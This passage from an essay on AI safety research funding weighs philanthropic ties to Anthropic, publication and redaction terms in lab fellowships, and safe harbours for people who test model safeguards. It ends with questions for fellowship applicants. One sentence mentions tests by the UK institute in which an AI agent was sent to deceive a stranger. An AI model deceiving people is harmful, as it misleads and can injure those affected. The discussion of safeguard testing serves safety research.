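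Some money comes from elsewhere. In 2024, METR announced support through The Audacious Project, which brings large donors together, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. That is more than a third of what Coefficient Giving gave to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, although the commitments may cover several years. A well-known evaluator like METR can probably raise money more easily than a new fellowship.

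Critics also doubt that philanthropic money is separate from the labs. In a polemical post, Bass (2026) puts Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and says it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concludes that METR and many other safety groups can't afford for Anthropic to fail, and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll".

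That last claim is false, since METR takes no payment from Anthropic. The weaker claim, that safety groups could gain indirectly from Anthropic's success, is worth answering. If the $7.7 billion figure is right, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Good Ventures $77 million, more than METR raised in those six months. A foundation that gave away 5% of its assets each year would then have about $3.9 million less to give annually, spread over everything it supports. One newcomer's critical paper would have almost no effect on the foundation's giving, though a finding that led a government to block a release could reduce it substantially.

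For this to bias research, though, the people who choose the grants would have to care about the portfolio, and researchers would have to know that they care and adjust what they write. Both could happen, but a fellow who wants a job at a lab has a much more direct reason to hold back. It is also unclear which findings would help Anthropic's share price. For example, METR's estimate that the company is moving twice as fast might please investors and alarm regulators.

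Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff raise the same worry more sharply. Some employees have pledged large parts of their equity to charity, and if the company keeps growing, these gifts could rival what Coefficient Giving spends. Critics fear that this would indirectly make researchers dependent on the company again. The donors would own shares in the company that the recipients study, and many would still work there. Even unselfish donors would tend to support research they admire, much of it done by former colleagues, so industrial selection could happen without any direction from the company.

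Defenders can answer that employees disagree with one another, that many of them cared about AI risk before they had any money, and that a donor who has sold the shares no longer gains when the company does. These are fair points, and refusing the money could mean that useful work never happens. But selling the shares doesn't change the donor's taste in research, and having several donors may not protect a non-profit if they all work at the same company. A non-profit that gets $600,000 from each of ten Anthropic employees could lose the money as quickly as one that gets $6 million from a single foundation, if all ten read the same criticism of it on the same morning.

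The conditions of a gift may therefore matter more than its source. An endowment would help most, because the donor can't take it back. Training 200 fellows on Anthropic's terms costs about $25 million, so an endowment that paid out 5% a year would need $500 million. At MATS's rates for stipend and compute, $130 million would be enough. Trustees from outside the labs could choose the fellows without having to please the original donors again.

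### Safeguards that a contract or programme can provide

A written right to publish after a fixed delay would deal with the most serious uncertainty about lab-run fellowships. Many universities insist on something similar when a company sponsors research. METR used a strict version in its work with four labs. It sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, then made small edits in response and published. The lab would give up its veto, and a week might be too short to fix a security fault. The fellow would lose time, since a 30-day delay on a 17-week placement would mean handing over a draft by the end of week 12 to publish before the stipend ends.

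The contract should also limit what the lab can remove in that time. The contract for Anthropic's pilot with outside groups studying Claude conversations set such limits, which is much better than giving the lab a general right of approval. But the acceleration study shows how much a lab can remove for confidentiality alone, so researchers also need the right to disclose that something is missing. METR is allowed to say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was removed. The drawback for the lab is that a redaction attracts attention.

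It also helps if an outsider can see the unredacted original. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted version of an earlier risk report, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. A fellowship could appoint one such reader for the whole cohort. The reader would have to promise secrecy and have enough standing to tell a lab that a redaction was unjustified.

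Disclosing funding takes little effort, but researchers often fail to do it, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research. Discussions about a job are harder to disclose, because a candidate may not want colleagues to know about an application that fails. According to Bot Mutiny, however, METR disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Fellows could at least state in their papers whether they had applied for a job at the sponsor. Readers would then know about the conflict, although it would still exist.

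Outside members on selection panels could stop a lab from rejecting able critics. Constellation's part in Anthropic's interviews is the closest existing arrangement, but there is no good evidence on whether it changes who gets in. A panel also can't admit people who never apply, and much of the narrowing of views may come from who chooses to apply. Reading 150 shortlisted applications for 20 minutes each takes 50 hours, which a lab could easily pay for, though panel members' pay should not depend on being invited back.

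Letting fellows propose their own projects would widen the choice of questions. MATS already lets its experienced residents set their own agendas, but beginners would waste more time on ideas that a mentor could have ruled out, and one wasted month is a quarter of a four-month placement. A compromise is to give each fellow control of a fifth of the compute budget. At Anthropic's rates that is $12,000, which would rent a powerful GPU for about 4,000 hours at $3 an hour. That would pay for a respectable small study and leave most of the money for the mentor's project.

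The last safeguard, a safe harbour, is for people outside the fellowships. Someone who tests a model's safeguards through a public interface may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close their account or sue. A safe harbour is a company's promise to do neither if the person tests in good faith, avoids needless harm and reports dangerous faults privately first. Software companies have long made such promises to people who look for security flaws. A lab would have to tolerate more attempts to break its models, some by people only pretending to be researchers. The fellow or student would gain considerable freedom, because testing would no longer require the lab's prior approval. But a company can waive only its own claims. If a newcomer's experiment sent an AI agent to deceive a stranger, as happened in the UK institute's tests, a lab's safe harbour would not protect the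 newcomer from the stranger's claims.

### What to ask before accepting a place

Most of these protections cost an applicant nothing to ask about. The best time is after the offer and before signing, when the programme has already decided that it wants the person. Useful questions include:

1. Who signs my contract, who pays me, and who can end the placement early?
2. Who may review my paper, for how many days, and on what grounds? Can the lab stop it altogether?
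3. If the lab removes something, may I disclose that in the paper?
4. Would I have to promise not to criticise the lab, and would that promise last after I leave?
5. May I propose my own project, or change mentor if the first one doesn't work out?
6. Does the project need anything that the lab could withdraw, and could I finish without it?
7. How many projects in the last cohort never appeared, and why?
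8. How many fellows wanted a job at the lab, how many got an offer, and when did they find out?
9. May I speak to a former fellow who did not go on to work there?

The answers to questions 2 to 4 should be in writing, because whoever gave an informal assurance may have left by the time the paper is ready. Applicants with little savings should also ask whether the stipend continues if a review runs past the end of the placement. A month's delay would be a nuisance for Ilse, the physicist with a university post waiting, but a fellow who had to pay rent that month might agree to move the awkward figure to the appendix to avoid the delay.
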